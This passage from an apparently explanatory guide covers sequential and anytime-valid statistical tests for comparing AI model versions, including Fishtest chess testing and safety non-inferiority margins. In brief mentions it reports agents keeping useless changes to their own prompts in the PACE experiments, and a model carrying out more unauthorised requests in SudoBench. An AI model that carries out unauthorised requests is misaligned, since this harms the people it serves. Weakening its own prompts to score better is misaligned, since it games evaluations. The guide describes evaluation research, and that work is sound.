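5. Stop and declare the new version better if the total reaches 2.77. Stop and keep the old version if it falls to −1.56. Otherwise, judge another prompt.

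The total is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are if the true share is 55% than if it is 50%. This ratio is 16 at the upper bound, so any sequence of results that ends there is at most 1/16 as probable under a share of 50% as under 55%. The test reaches the upper bound about 80% of the time when the share is 55%, so it does so at most about 80%/16, or 5%, of the time when the share is 50%, regardless of the number of looks.

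This rule is equivalent to declaring the new version better once it leads by about 28 wins, plus one more for every 20 decisive pairs so far. In Example A, the new version leads by 60 after 600 decisive pairs, which exceeds the required lead of about 58.

To find the average length, divide the average final total by the average step. If the true share is 55%, the test ends at 2.77 about 80% of the time and at −1.56 the rest, for an average of 1.91. The average step is 0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054, or about 0.0050, so the test takes about 380 decisive pairs. *Inferring About the Average Value of Audit Errors from Sequential Ratio Tests* gives the general formulas, which cover any true value. With 40% ties, they give:

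| True decisive win share | Average decisive pairs | Average judgments | Chance of declaring the new version better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 270 | 450 | 5% |
| 53% | 440 | 730 | 46% |
| 55% | 380 | 630 | 80% |
| 60% | 180 | 300 | 99% |
| Fixed test, any share | 620 | 1,030 | 5% at 50%, 80% at 55% |

(The fixed test needs 1,030 judgments here instead of 1,300 because it is one-sided.)

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. The theorem applies only when the true share equals one of the two hypothesized values, here 50% and 55%. The test takes longest when the true share lies between them, because the running total then has little steady drift in either direction.

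Individual runs vary a lot in length. If the true share is 53%, about 23% of runs need more decisive pairs than the fixed test, and one in 20 needs more than about 1,190 pairs (nearly 2,000 judgments). Even at 55%, about 16% of runs need more pairs than the fixed test. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that an SPRT has no maximum sample size, unlike a group sequential design.

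A team can cap the test at, say, 1,200 decisive pairs and keep the old version if the result is still undecided. The cap cannot raise the false positive rate, because it only removes chances to declare the new version better. If the new version's true share of decisive wins is 55%, the cap reduces power by less than 2 percentage points.

Wald's formulas are approximate because the total usually jumps slightly past a bound instead of landing on it. According to *Efficiency in sequential testing*, his thresholds tend to give error rates below the stated ones. The effect is small when each step is tiny compared with the bounds, as it is here.

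*AgentAssay* (2026) applies the SPRT to AI agents, though it tests one agent's pass rate against a standard instead of comparing two versions in pairs. It reports that a fixed test needs 109 trials to distinguish a pass rate of 90% from 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a regression. It reports that the SPRT needs an average of 52 trials if the agent is fine and 34 if it has regressed. The figure of 34 looks too low, because Wald's formulas give about 54 in both cases. That is a saving of about half, not the 69% that the paper reports for a regressed agent.

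### Chess engines as a long-running example

Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, have faced the same problem for years. They propose many small changes, most of which have little effect on playing strength, and many games end in ties. Their testing system, Fishtest, plays the changed version against the current one on many computers until a sequential test reaches a decision.

Wald's test requires the exact probability of every outcome under both hypotheses. When games can end in draws, a hypothesis about the difference in strength doesn't determine these probabilities. According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, Fishtest therefore uses a generalised SPRT, which replaces the unknown values with the estimates that best fit the data under each hypothesis. Its error rates approach those of the ordinary SPRT only as the allowed error rates become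 very small, so in practice they are approximate.

The same idea works for paired judgments with any kind of score. If d is the average difference so far over N prompts, s² is the variance of the differences, and the hypotheses are δ₀ and δ₁, then

log-likelihood ratio ≈ N (δ₁ − δ₀) (d − (δ₀ + δ₁)/2) / s²

For Example A, with hypotheses of 0 and 6 points, this gives 3.02. Wald's calculation on the decisive pairs gives 3.01.

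#### Scoring two games as one unit

Fishtest starts each game from a set opening position, and the two versions play each opening twice, swapping colours. It scores the pair of games as one unit with five possible results, from two losses to two wins. An opening that strongly favours White tends to produce one win for each version. Those two results cancel in the pair's score, but a test that treated the games as independent would count both as noise.

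Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) shows how much pairing can reduce the number of games needed. In one test of 78,172 games, the changed version won 20,207, lost 19,894 and drew the rest. If the games were independent, this lead of 313 would give a z of 1.56. Scored in pairs, the same games give a z of 2.64. Each version won once in about 13,000 of the 39,086 pairs, and the variance is 35% of what it would be for independent games. Without pairing, the test would need nearly three times as many games for the same precision.

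The saving used to be much smaller. Michel (2019), in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, measured a 15% reduction in variance on Fishtest games, and another contributor to the discussion found 17%. Fishtest now uses more lopsided openings, which probably explains most of the change.

An AI judge that favours the answer it reads first is like a chess opening that favours White. Judging each prompt in both orders and averaging the verdicts also gives five possible scores, and the position bias cancels in the same way. But the two chess games are new contests, whereas the judge reads the same two answers twice, so its verdicts will often agree simply because the answers haven't changed. If the judge in Example A always gave the same verdict in both orders, counting 2,000 separate verdicts would raise z from 2.45 to 3.46 without any new evidence. Treating each prompt's average score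 as one observation avoids both mistakes.

#### Choosing the bounds

Fishtest sets its two hypotheses in normalised Elo, which measures the gain per game relative to the noise in the results. According to Stockfish, this makes the length of a test predictable, because the expected length depends only on the bounds and not on the share of draws or the choice of openings. With bounds of 0 and 2 and 5% error rates, Wald's formulas give an average of about 160,000 games if the true gain equals either bound, and about 260,000 if it lies halfway between them. The test of 78,172 games had these bounds but finished sooner because the observed gain was about 3.3.

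For paired judgments, the equivalent measure is δ/√ψ, which is 0.077 in Example A and 0.058 in Example B. It is useful for predicting how many pairs a test will need, but less useful for deciding what to release, because the same value can correspond to very different leads. A value of 0.077 means a 6-point lead when 60% of pairs are decisive, but only a 2.7-point lead when 12% are. A team that cares about the lead users will notice should set its bounds in δ.

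The bounds also depend on the claim being tested. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* requires most changes to pass a test with short games and then another with long games. Changes that simplify the code only have to pass non-regression tests, with bounds such as −1.75 and 0.25, because simpler code is worth having even if the program plays no better. These tests are close to non-inferiority tests. A change that makes the program slightly weaker can still pass, and many such changes could add up to a noticeable loss.

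The length of these tests is hard to predict for any single change. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1755* (2025) lists a simplification that passed its short-game test after 16,352 games and its long-game test, with the same bounds, after 94,014. *SPRT questions*, a question on a chess forum, describes a run that was still undecided after 233,707 games, with a total of 0.72 and bounds of −2.94 and 2.94.

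Passing a sequential test doesn't show that a change helps under other conditions. The change that passed after 78,172 games also passed another test at very long thinking times. When the developers measured it at short thinking times, it appeared to be 1.5 Elo points weaker, with a margin of error of 1.5.

### How much early stopping saves on AI benchmarks

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) tried planned looks on existing results for models that read images. They used a Pocock-type design on six data sets with about 14,400 questions in total, starting with 600 and adding more in batches. They drew 1,000 pairs of models from the 50 best on a public leaderboard and stopped each comparison once the difference was significant.

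When two models differed by more than 2 points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the evaluation. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically used every question and often still found no significant difference. Adding a rule that stopped the comparison once the models appeared to differ by less than 2 points greatly reduced the amount of evaluation needed for the closest pairs.

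The sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed test of 1,200 questions. The comparison favors the sequential method because it could use up to 12 times as many questions when needed. A fixed test of all 14,400 would have at least as much power, and Arviv and colleagues note that their fixed-size test is more powerful for a given number of questions. The sequential method's advantage is that it can stop before running all 14,400 questions when the answer is already clear.

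They also simulated a release decision where a team replaces its model only if the new one is at least 2 points better. For 100 random pairs from the top 15 models, the evaluation stopped when the data showed such a gain or made it look unlikely. It used 63% of the questions on average, a saving of 37%. The 37% saving is probably a better guide for comparing versions than the 60% saving on clear differences, because successive versions of one model are often only a point or two apart.

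Arviv and colleagues say that a user can stop for any reason and keep the statistical guarantees. With planned looks, that is true only if the result must cross the threshold for that look before the team declares a winner. A team that stops early because its budget ran out keeps the guarantees, but loses them if it then tests the unfinished data at the ordinary 5% level.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, likewise found that savings depend on how far apart the models are, and that close ones may need almost the whole benchmark. It also notes that testing in stages can take longer overall, since each batch has to finish before the next can start. A team that can run all 1,300 prompts in parallel within an hour may reasonably decide that skipping 240 of them is not worth the wait. Early stopping is more useful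 when each judgment takes a person's time or a full day of computation by an agent.

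## Tests that stay valid whenever you stop

Planned looks and Wald's test both require a team to fix its stopping rule in advance and follow it. In practice, teams often watch the running totals, stop when the money runs out or the result looks convincing, and ask for another 500 prompts when it looks close. An anytime-valid test keeps its false positive rate however often the team looks and whatever its reason for stopping. The simplest kind works like a series of bets.

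### Betting on the new version

Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets a fixed fraction of it, λ, on the new version winning each decisive pair:

1. Choose λ between 0 and 1 before seeing any results.
2. For each win, multiply the money by 1 + λ.
3. For each loss, multiply it by 1 − λ.
4. For each tie, leave it unchanged.
5. Declare the new version better if the money ever reaches 20 units.

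If wins and losses are equally likely, the next decisive pair multiplies the money by ½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1 on average. This holds whatever happened before, so the expected amount stays at 1 unit after any number of prompts. If the new version is worse, the expected amount falls. The amount is therefore an e-value, which is a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis holds.

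Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often a gambler in such a game gets rich:

probability that the money ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20 units, which happens with probability q. The gambler's average holding is then at least 20q. A fair game cannot raise that average above 1, so q is at most 1/20, or 5%. This limit holds however often the team looks at the results, so it can check after every judgment or add unplanned prompts. Reaching 20 counts even if the money later falls.

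The argument relies on each decisive pair being a fair coin toss given all the earlier ones, which may not hold when prompts are related. If the groups of related prompts are equal in size, the team can instead place one bet per group, multiplying the money by 1 + λd, where d is the group's average difference. The same formula works for any score difference between −1 and +1, including the average of two verdicts from a judge that saw the answers in both orders.

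### Example A and the price of free stopping

With λ fixed at 0.1, Example A's 330 wins and 270 losses give 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰, or about 20.2, just above the 20 needed for a one-sided test at the 5% level. If one of the wins had been a loss, the final value would have been 16.5, and the test would not have passed. An ordinary one-sided test of the same data, run once at the end, has a p-value of about 0.007, far below 0.05. The first test is harder to pass because it lets you stop at any time.

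The running total here is the same as in Wald's test of 50% against 55%, because 1.1 is 0.55/0.50 and 0.9 is 0.45/0.50. Wald's test had an upper bound of 16 and a lower bound at which the team also had to stop. The betting test requires a ratio of 20 and has no lower bound. A team can still stop when the betting money runs low, but this reduces the test's power.

For a two-sided test, the team splits the starting unit between one gambler who bets on the new version and another who bets on the old. In Example A the first gambler's result is 20.2 and the second's is almost zero. The average is about 10, so the test does not reject. To reject, one of the two has to reach about 40. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* runs both tests but stops when either reaches 20, which keeps the chance of naming the worse model as better at 5% or less. If the two models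 are exactly equal, the chance of naming either one as better can approach 10%, so the paper recommends a threshold of 40 for that case.

The table compares designs for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power to detect Example A's 6-point lead. The betting test uses λ = 0.1 in each direction, and its figures are approximate.

| Design | Maximum judgments | Average if the true lead is 6 points | Average if the versions are equal |
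|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | 1,340 | 1,060 | 1,330 |
| Betting, a look after every judgment | 1,770 | 1,060 | 1,740 |

If the lead is as large as planned, the betting test needs no more samples on average than O'Brien–Fleming. It needs more when chance makes the lead look smaller than it is, or when the two versions are equally good.

### How much to bet

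Those figures flatter the betting test, because 0.1 is the best possible stake for Example A. The best constant λ is the lead divided by the number of decisive pairs, here 60/600, and nobody knows that in advance. Other stakes do worse:

| λ | Final value in Example A | Win share above which the money grows in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 50.5% |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 51.3% |
| 0.1 | 20.2 | 52.5% |
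| 0.2 | 0.9 | 55.0% |
| 0.5 | practically 0 | 63.1% |

A stake that is too small earns little, and one twice the best size earns nothing because each loss takes away more than a win can recover. The false positive rate stays at 5% or less for every λ. In Example B, even the best stake, 0.17, would give a final total of only 5.3.

A large stake works best when the difference between versions is large. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) used λ = 0.5 to decide whether AI agents should keep changes to their own prompts. At that stake, eight wins in a row are enough to pass, compared with 32 at λ = 0.1. The agents were small Qwen2.5 models, and every change was tested on the same 40 questions. In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction whose removal raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Agents that followed the rule of keeping any change with a higher score accepted three or more changes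 per run, and 30% to 42% of those did not help on 120 fresh questions. Agents that used the betting test kept only the removal of the harmful instruction. When no real improvement was available, agents accepted 13 to 21 changes per run under the higher-score rule and fewer than one under the betting test.

A fixed-size paired test did almost as well in these experiments, so most of the benefit came from running a test at all. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction worth about 18 points, the betting test recovered 14 of those points on average. The guarantee applies to each change separately, so an agent that tries 200 useless changes could keep up to ten of them on average. Because the agent proposes new changes after seeing results on the same 40 questions, ZayxShawn concedes that whether the guarantee holds for a whole run has to be tested by experiment.

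A team that can't predict the size of the difference can avoid guessing λ in two ways. It can use a mixture, which splits the starting unit among several values of λ and adds up the results. The mixture is valid because an average of e-values is still an e-value, even if they all use the same data. The team can instead adapt λ as results come in, as long as each bet depends only on earlier results. *Sample Efficient Ranking* sets the stake from the win share so far, up to a cap. If the new version has won 55% of its comparisons, the next win multiplies the money by 1.1.

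Both methods can weaken the test. Dividing the unit evenly among all win shares from 0% to 100% gives only about 1.0 for Example A, because most of the money goes on shares such as 10% or 90% that no pair of similar versions would produce. A standard rule for adapting the stake, which uses the win share so far after adding one win and one loss, gives exactly the same result. Dividing the unit evenly among shares from 50% to 60% gives about 10 in a one-sided test. Since successive versions of a model rarely differ by much, a team should put most of the money on small stakes, which correspond to win shares near 50%.

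### Kotawala's measurement of the price

Kotawala applied an anytime-valid test to the leaderboards described earlier. The test gives equal weight to 98 possible shares of decisive questions won, from 1% to 99% excluding 50%. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, being able to stop at any time multiplies the number of questions needed by about 2.15. At that rate, detecting Example B's 2-point gain would take about 5,050 questions instead of 2,350. The number of unresolved comparisons rises from 11 to 14 out of 40 on the first leaderboard, and from 4 to 5 out of 9 on MMLU-Pro.

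The extra MMLU-Pro pair is Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, which are 1.88 points apart. Reflection-70B alone was right on 1,680 questions and Arcee-Blitz alone on 1,454, and the exact p-value is 0.000058. Kotawala appears to be mistaken in writing that these data fail to cross the anytime-valid threshold. The mixture defined in the paper's appendix gives an e-value of about 79 for these counts, well above the threshold of 20. With 3,134 decisive pairs, the mixture requires a lead of about 206, and the actual lead is 226.

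The pair does fall short of a different standard, the 80% power that Kotawala requires before calling a gap resolved. The fixed test needs 5,787 questions to reach that power. By Kotawala's factor of 2.15, an anytime-valid test needs about 12,440, slightly more than the benchmark has. The existing results pass the anytime-valid test, but by this estimate a new evaluation of the same size would have slightly less than an 80% chance of passing. Likewise, the result in Example A was significant even though its resolution ratio was below 1.

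Kotawala also simulated the test 600 times for each of two pairs of models on ARC-Challenge. With no true difference, it gave false positives in 3.5% and 4.3% of runs. With the real differences, it stopped on average after 1.84 to 2.32 times as many questions as a fixed test needs for 80% power. These ratios overstate the extra questions that sequential testing requires, because the sequential test found the difference in 97% to 100% of runs. A fixed test with 97% power would need 1.88 times as many questions as one with 80% power.

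### Confidence sequences

A betting test can check any value of δ. To test whether δ equals some value m, the gambler's money changes by a factor of 1 + λ(d − m), where d is the usual score of +1, −1 or 0. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain how to turn such tests into a confidence sequence, which is an interval that the team can update after every judgment:

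1. Run a separate test for every candidate value at the same time.
2. After each judgment, discard the values whose tests have reached 20.
3. Report the values that remain.

A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval at every sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Its intervals are wider than an ordinary 95% interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. For Example A, the even mixture over all win shares gives a range of 48% to 62% for the decisive win share, compared with 51% to 59% for the ordinary interval.

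Confidence sequences are especially useful for testing non-inferiority and equivalence. The team can stop for non-inferiority as soon as the whole interval lies above minus the margin, and for equivalence as soon as it lies between minus and plus the margin. The team can also start out hoping to show that the new version is better and settle for showing that it is not worse by more than the margin. This needs no correction as long as the team fixed the margin beforehand.

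In Example B, a margin of 2 points makes the value to reject m = −0.02. With λ = 0.2, a win multiplies the money by 1.204, a loss by 0.804 and a tie by 1.004. The final value is about 270, above the 40 needed for a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, so the new version is non-inferior. The 880 ties alone multiply the money by about 34, whereas in a test of superiority they would leave it unchanged.

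However, margins are hard to justify. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) argues that analysts should report the smallest margin the data support instead of testing a fixed one. The idea dates to the 1970s. Critics object that the data always pass a test against a margin calculated from them, and that the same margin would pass in a repeat of the experiment only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that decision-makers need a reliable limit on how bad the true difference could be, and that the reported margin gives them one.

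E-values can also produce a curve of margins, one for each error rate. With ordinary intervals, a reader who looks at the 90%, 95% and 99% versions and picks the most convenient loses the guarantee. The e-value curve still gives that reader a weaker guarantee, that the ratio of the true error probability to the chosen rate is at most 1 on average. This solves a reporting problem, but a team still needs to set its own tolerance before it can decide whether to release.

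### Choosing which questions to ask

Several 2026 papers try to reduce the number of questions further by choosing informative ones. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses older models' results on the same benchmark to predict which questions a new model will get right. At each step, the method draws a question, favouring those that will reduce the uncertainty most. It then corrects the average prediction by the error on that question, divided by the question's chance of selection. The number of questions is fixed in advance, but Hsu and Shekhar extended the method with confidence sequences so that the evaluator can stop at any time.

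In their simulations on benchmarks of 500 questions, drawing questions at random was unexpectedly often as good as using the more elaborate rules, and no rule was best everywhere. If a rule makes some questions very unlikely to be drawn, each needs a large correction when it is drawn, so the gambler has to bet cautiously. The predictions also got worse when the new model was unlike the older ones. The method estimates one model's accuracy, so running it separately on two versions would lose the benefit of pairing.

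*Sample Efficient Ranking* does compare pairs. It uses an AI model to predict which prompts will produce a clear preference, favours those prompts and adjusts the bets for the uneven selection. This needed fewer human judgments than random selection in 57% to 59% of trials, a modest advantage. The full method ranked 17 to 46 models using 7% to 22% of the available judgments, and the rankings were almost as good as those from all the data. But most of that saving wouldn't help a team with two versions, because it comes from a sorting algorithm, which can rank 46 models with about 200 comparisons instead of all 1,035 possible pairs.

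### Fixed benchmarks and separate groups of prompts

On a fixed benchmark, a betting test can wrongly favour one version when the two have equal average scores. Suppose a new version is 10 points better at mathematics and 10 points worse at writing, and the benchmark has equal numbers of both kinds of question. The average difference is zero, but a gambler who backs the new version will still make money by betting more on the mathematics questions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* that their kind of test avoids this error only if the stake on each block of questions is proportional to the block's share of the benchmark. A block can be a single question or a whole conversation whose turns depend on each other.

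Their method runs every model on the whole benchmark repeatedly and updates the evidence after each complete run. It tests whether one model leads another by more than a chosen margin and corrects for the number of pairs compared. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it resolved 41 of the 45 pairs among ten models after two runs, 67% fewer than the best alternative needed. These conclusions apply only to the questions in the benchmark. The runs also have to be independent, and Gao and colleagues warn that using different random seeds doesn't ensure this if the runs share a cache.

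Another approach is to reveal the questions of a fixed benchmark in random order. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) did this for ten groups of HellaSwag questions, with a stake of 0.25. The larger of two GPT-Neo models led by 22.8 points on average, and the larger of two GPT-2 models by 9.0. A team that used the same stake to compare successive versions of one model, where gaps are usually smaller, would often fail to detect a real improvement.

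Drawing separate conclusions for each group of prompts takes more judgments than drawing one overall conclusion. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, compares one pooled confidence sequence with separate sequences for J groups. In a simple case with equal groups, the separate sequences make the interval for the overall difference at least √J times as wide, so reaching a decision takes roughly J times as many judgments. A team that wants a guarantee for each of six languages would need about six times as many judgments as a team that only wants the overall difference. If the overall difference is enough, Hait recommends by default drawing prompts in the same proportions as real use and pooling them.

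If a team needs a separate interval for each group, it should spread the judgments across groups more evenly than the traffic. Hait shows that, for equally noisy groups, the number of judgments in each should be proportional to its share of traffic to the power 2/3. With 80% of requests in one language and 20% in another, about 72% of the judgments should go to the first and 28% to the second.

### Bayesian stopping guarantees precision

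*Knowing When to Stop*, published by Toby Pilditch of the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026, describes software called optstop, which instead estimates one model's score using Bayesian analysis. It normally stops when the 97% credible interval (the range that contains the true score with 97% probability, according to that analysis) is narrower than 5 points. It can also stop when more data barely narrows the interval. For scores below 1%, it runs longer in case the model has rare successes that haven't appeared yet.

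Pilditch tried the method on nine evaluations, each with about 200 questions and ten answers per question. It would have skipped 57% to 97% of the answers and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. With continuous scores, it stopped after 54 to 142 answers, so some questions had no answers at all.

This rule guarantees a narrow interval but does not control error rates. In one set of simulations, Pilditch found that nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. An interval 5 points wide is also too wide to distinguish two versions that differ by a point or two.

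Bayesian probabilities depend only on the data and the prior, which is why Bayesians often say that the stopping rule doesn't matter, but the rule does affect the false positive rate. With a flat prior, a 97.5% probability that the new version is better corresponds roughly to a two-sided p-value of 0.05. A team that checks after each of five batches, and stops once either version's probability of being better passes 97.5%, will therefore name a winner about 14% of the time when the versions are equal. In a paired comparison, it is much safer to stop once the interval for the difference is narrow enough, because its width hardly depends on which version is ahead.

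### Who controls the stopping

| What determines when the evaluation ends | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| All the prompts run, and nobody acts on partial results | Fixed test |
| A script or a person checks at planned points | Group sequential, usually O'Brien–Fleming |
| A program checks after every judgment and obeys two bounds | Likelihood-ratio test |
| People can see the results and may stop or extend for any reason | Anytime-valid test or confidence sequence |

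For a single release decision on a few thousand prompts, a fixed or O'Brien–Fleming design is usually best. The team controls the schedule, so it has little reason to give up statistical power for flexibility it won't use. Likelihood-ratio tests suit automated systems like Stockfish's. Anytime-valid tests suit a live dashboard, a leaderboard that keeps growing, or an expensive evaluation that a manager may cut short or extend after seeing the results.

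The team has to make this choice, and set the stake or mixture, before the first judgment. If it runs a fixed test, narrowly misses significance and then adds 500 prompts, it can't rescue the result by calculating an e-value with a stake chosen to suit data it has already seen. It can start a new betting test on only the 500 new prompts.

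## Comparing versions on safety-relevant behaviour

A new version can be better overall and still more often give harmful answers, mislead users about what it has done, or refuse requests that it should accept. The paired tests work for these failures too, but failures are usually rare, so nearly all pairs are ties. Also, releasing a version that has become less safe may do far more harm than holding back one that has not.

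### How many pairs a rare failure takes

Suppose the old version fails on 1% of prompts and the new one on 2%. The number of pairs needed depends on how much the failures overlap. If the new version fails wherever the old one did and on another 1% of prompts, only those extra failures are decisive, so the decisive rate is 1%. A two-sided 5% test then needs about 780 pairs for 80% power. If the two versions hardly ever fail on the same prompt, the decisive rate is close to 3% and the same test needs about 2,350 pairs.

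| Rise in failure rate | Pairs if every old failure recurs | Pairs if failures hardly overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 70 | 230 |
| 1% to 2% | 780 | 2,350 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 7,840 | 23,500 |

Pairing gains almost nothing in the last column, because two separate sets of prompts would have to be about as large. The normal approximation is more accurate than one might expect. With 780 pairs and complete overlap, a team can expect only about eight decisive pairs. The exact test requires at least six, all against the new version, which happens 79% of the time.

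The team should test harmful answers and wrongful refusals separately, because a change can reduce one while increasing the other. *SudoBench* contains a clear example, although it compares settings of one model instead of two versions. Each scenario pairs a request that the agent should carry out with a nearly identical one that it should refuse, and the agent passes only if it gets both right. In one set of 45 scenarios, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 who wrote each document led it to carry out 14 more of the authorised requests and 12 more of the unauthorised ones. Neither count included any changes in the other direction, so both differences were highly significant. But the number of scenarios passed rose by only two, with a p-value of 0.5, so the combined score alone would not have revealed the loss of safety.

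### Finding no difference is not a pass

A team could release the new version unless a test finds it significantly worse, or only if a non-inferiority test rules out an unacceptable rise in the failure rate. The table compares these rules for a new version whose failure rate has risen from 1% to 2% and for one that is as safe as the old version. It assumes that the old and new versions rarely fail on the same test cases and that the largest acceptable rise is 1 percentage point.

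| Pairs | Less safe version passes if "not significantly worse" is enough | Equally safe version passes by the same rule | Less safe version passes a non-inferiority test | Equally safe version passes a non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 75% | 97.5% | 5% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 27% | 97.5% | 5% | 94% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 97.5% | 5% | over 99% |

The non-inferiority rule is the better default for safety because testing too little mostly holds back good versions, which gives the developer a reason to collect more data. Under the first rule, a developer who tests less is more likely to release a less safe version.

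The usual error rates, 5% for false alarms and 20% for missed differences, also suit a situation in which false alarms are the worse mistake. A team can instead work out the best cutoff from the costs. Suppose that a fifth of new versions have a 1-point rise in failures and the rest are unchanged. If the standard error is the same in both cases, the rule with the lowest average cost holds a version back when its observed rise exceeds

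δ/2 + (SE²/δ) × ln[(share unchanged × cost of a delay) / (share worse × cost of a bad release)]

Here δ is the 1-point rise. With 2,000 pairs and a decisive rate of 2.5%, the standard error is 0.35 points. If releasing a worse version is 20 times as bad as a needless delay, the cutoff is about 0.3 points, or six extra failures. This rule misses about 2% of the worse versions and holds back 20% of the unchanged ones. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is about 0.67 points, and the rule misses 18% of the worse versions and holds back 3% of the unchanged ones. These error rates are close to the usual convention.

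If one mistake is 20 times as bad as the other, a one-sided 5% test has about twice the expected loss of the best cutoff. Nobody knows exactly how bad each mistake is, but using the standard error rates without considering this amounts to assuming that the two are about equally bad.

### Ruling out a small rise

For a one-sided 5% non-inferiority test with 80% power, when the versions are equally safe and the margin is m,

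N ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² ψ / m² ≈ 6.18 ψ / m²

| Decisive rate (ψ) | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 0.5 points | Margin of 0.25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 310 | 1,240 | 4,950 |
| 2% | 1,240 | 4,950 | 19,800 |
| 4% | 2,470 | 9,890 | 39,600 |

If 2% of pairs are decisive and the two versions are equally safe, ruling out a rise of half a percentage point in unsafe behaviour takes about 4,950 pairs. If the new version is a quarter of a point safer, about 2,200 are enough. If it is a quarter of a point less safe, which is still within the margin, the team needs about 19,800.

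When a version never fails in testing, the normal approximation doesn't work, but the exact calculation is easy. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure give an upper bound of 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. To show with 95% confidence that a version fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

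The same bound works for pairs. If 600 pairs contain no prompt on which only the new version failed, such failures occur on at most about 0.5% of prompts, and the overall failure rate cannot have risen by more than that. Six hundred pairs is far fewer than 4,950, but the bound only helps when the new version fails on almost the same prompts as the old one. With a decisive rate of 2% and no change in safety, 600 pairs would contain about six new failures and six that had disappeared, and this turnover accounts for most of the pairs needed to clear a version.

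Repeated answers to the same prompt do not count as separate trials here either. Finding no failures may only mean that the judge missed them. If the judge catches half of all harmful answers, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

A judge's false alarms also matter more when failures are rare. If 1% of answers are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about half of its flags are wrong. With 5,000 pairs, the judge would flag only about 200 answers, so people can check all of them. They should also check a random sample of the answers that the judge passed.

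### Choosing a safety margin

A statistical calculation can give the number of prompts needed to test a margin, but it can't determine which margin is acceptable. Converting the margin into a number of incidents helps the people responsible for the consequences decide whether they would accept it. If users send 200,000 requests a month of the kind being tested, a margin of half a percentage point allows 1,000 extra failures a month.

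The old version's failure rate and past improvement also help in judging a margin of half a percentage point. That margin is a 50% increase in failures if the old version fails on 1% of prompts, but a 5% increase if it fails on 10%. If earlier safety work cut failures from 5% to 1%, accepting the margin risks losing an eighth of that gain.

Having enough prompts to test a margin is a bad reason for choosing it. With 500 pairs and a decisive rate of 2%, a team would need a margin of about 1.6 points to have 80% power. If 1.6 points is too large a margin to accept, the team needs more prompts.

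Margins should also differ by severity. Slightly rude answers and instructions for making a weapon should not be counted in the same failure rate, because a fall in the first could hide a rise in the second. For the worst outcomes, a team may decide that one confirmed case is enough to block a release without a statistical test. If the team finds no cases, the 3/n bound on the failure rate still applies.

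Small losses can add up over many releases. With 4,950 pairs and a margin of half a percentage point, a version that is a quarter of a point less safe passes about a third of the time. Ten such releases would add 2.5 points to the failure rate, even though each one passed. To prevent this, the team can compare every new version with a fixed reference version as well as with the previous one, and set a ceiling on the failure rate.

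### Stopping quickly for harm and slowly for clearance

A team doesn't need 5,000 prompts to notice that a version has become much less safe. It can use a sequential design that checks for harm throughout and considers clearance only at the end. For a margin of half a point and a decisive rate of about 2%, one such design is:

1. After each pair, take the number of prompts on which only the new version failed and subtract the number on which only the old one did.
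2. If this excess reaches 15, stop and hold the new version back.
3. After 5,000 pairs, clear the new version if the excess is below 25 − 1.645√(decisive pairs). With 100 decisive pairs, this allows an excess of at most 8.
4. Otherwise, keep the old version.

The 25 in step 3 is the average excess that a rise of half a percentage point would produce in 5,000 pairs. The table assumes that on 1% of prompts, the old version fails and the new one doesn't. The figures are approximate.

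| True rise in failure rate | Stopped for harm | Cleared | Average number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | nearly always | almost never | 300 |
| 2 points | nearly always | almost never | 750 |
| 0.5 points | 88% | under 5% | 2,800 |
| None | 13% | 79% | 4,770 |

The check for harm can only stop a version from being cleared, so it cannot make it easier for a less safe version to pass. It stops 13% of equally safe versions, but most of those would have failed to clear after 5,000 pairs anyway, so an equally safe version's chance of clearance falls only from 80% to 79%. A lower limit would detect harm sooner but hold back more good versions. With a limit of 12, detecting a 2-point rise would take about 600 pairs, and an equally safe version's chance of clearance would fall to about 74%.

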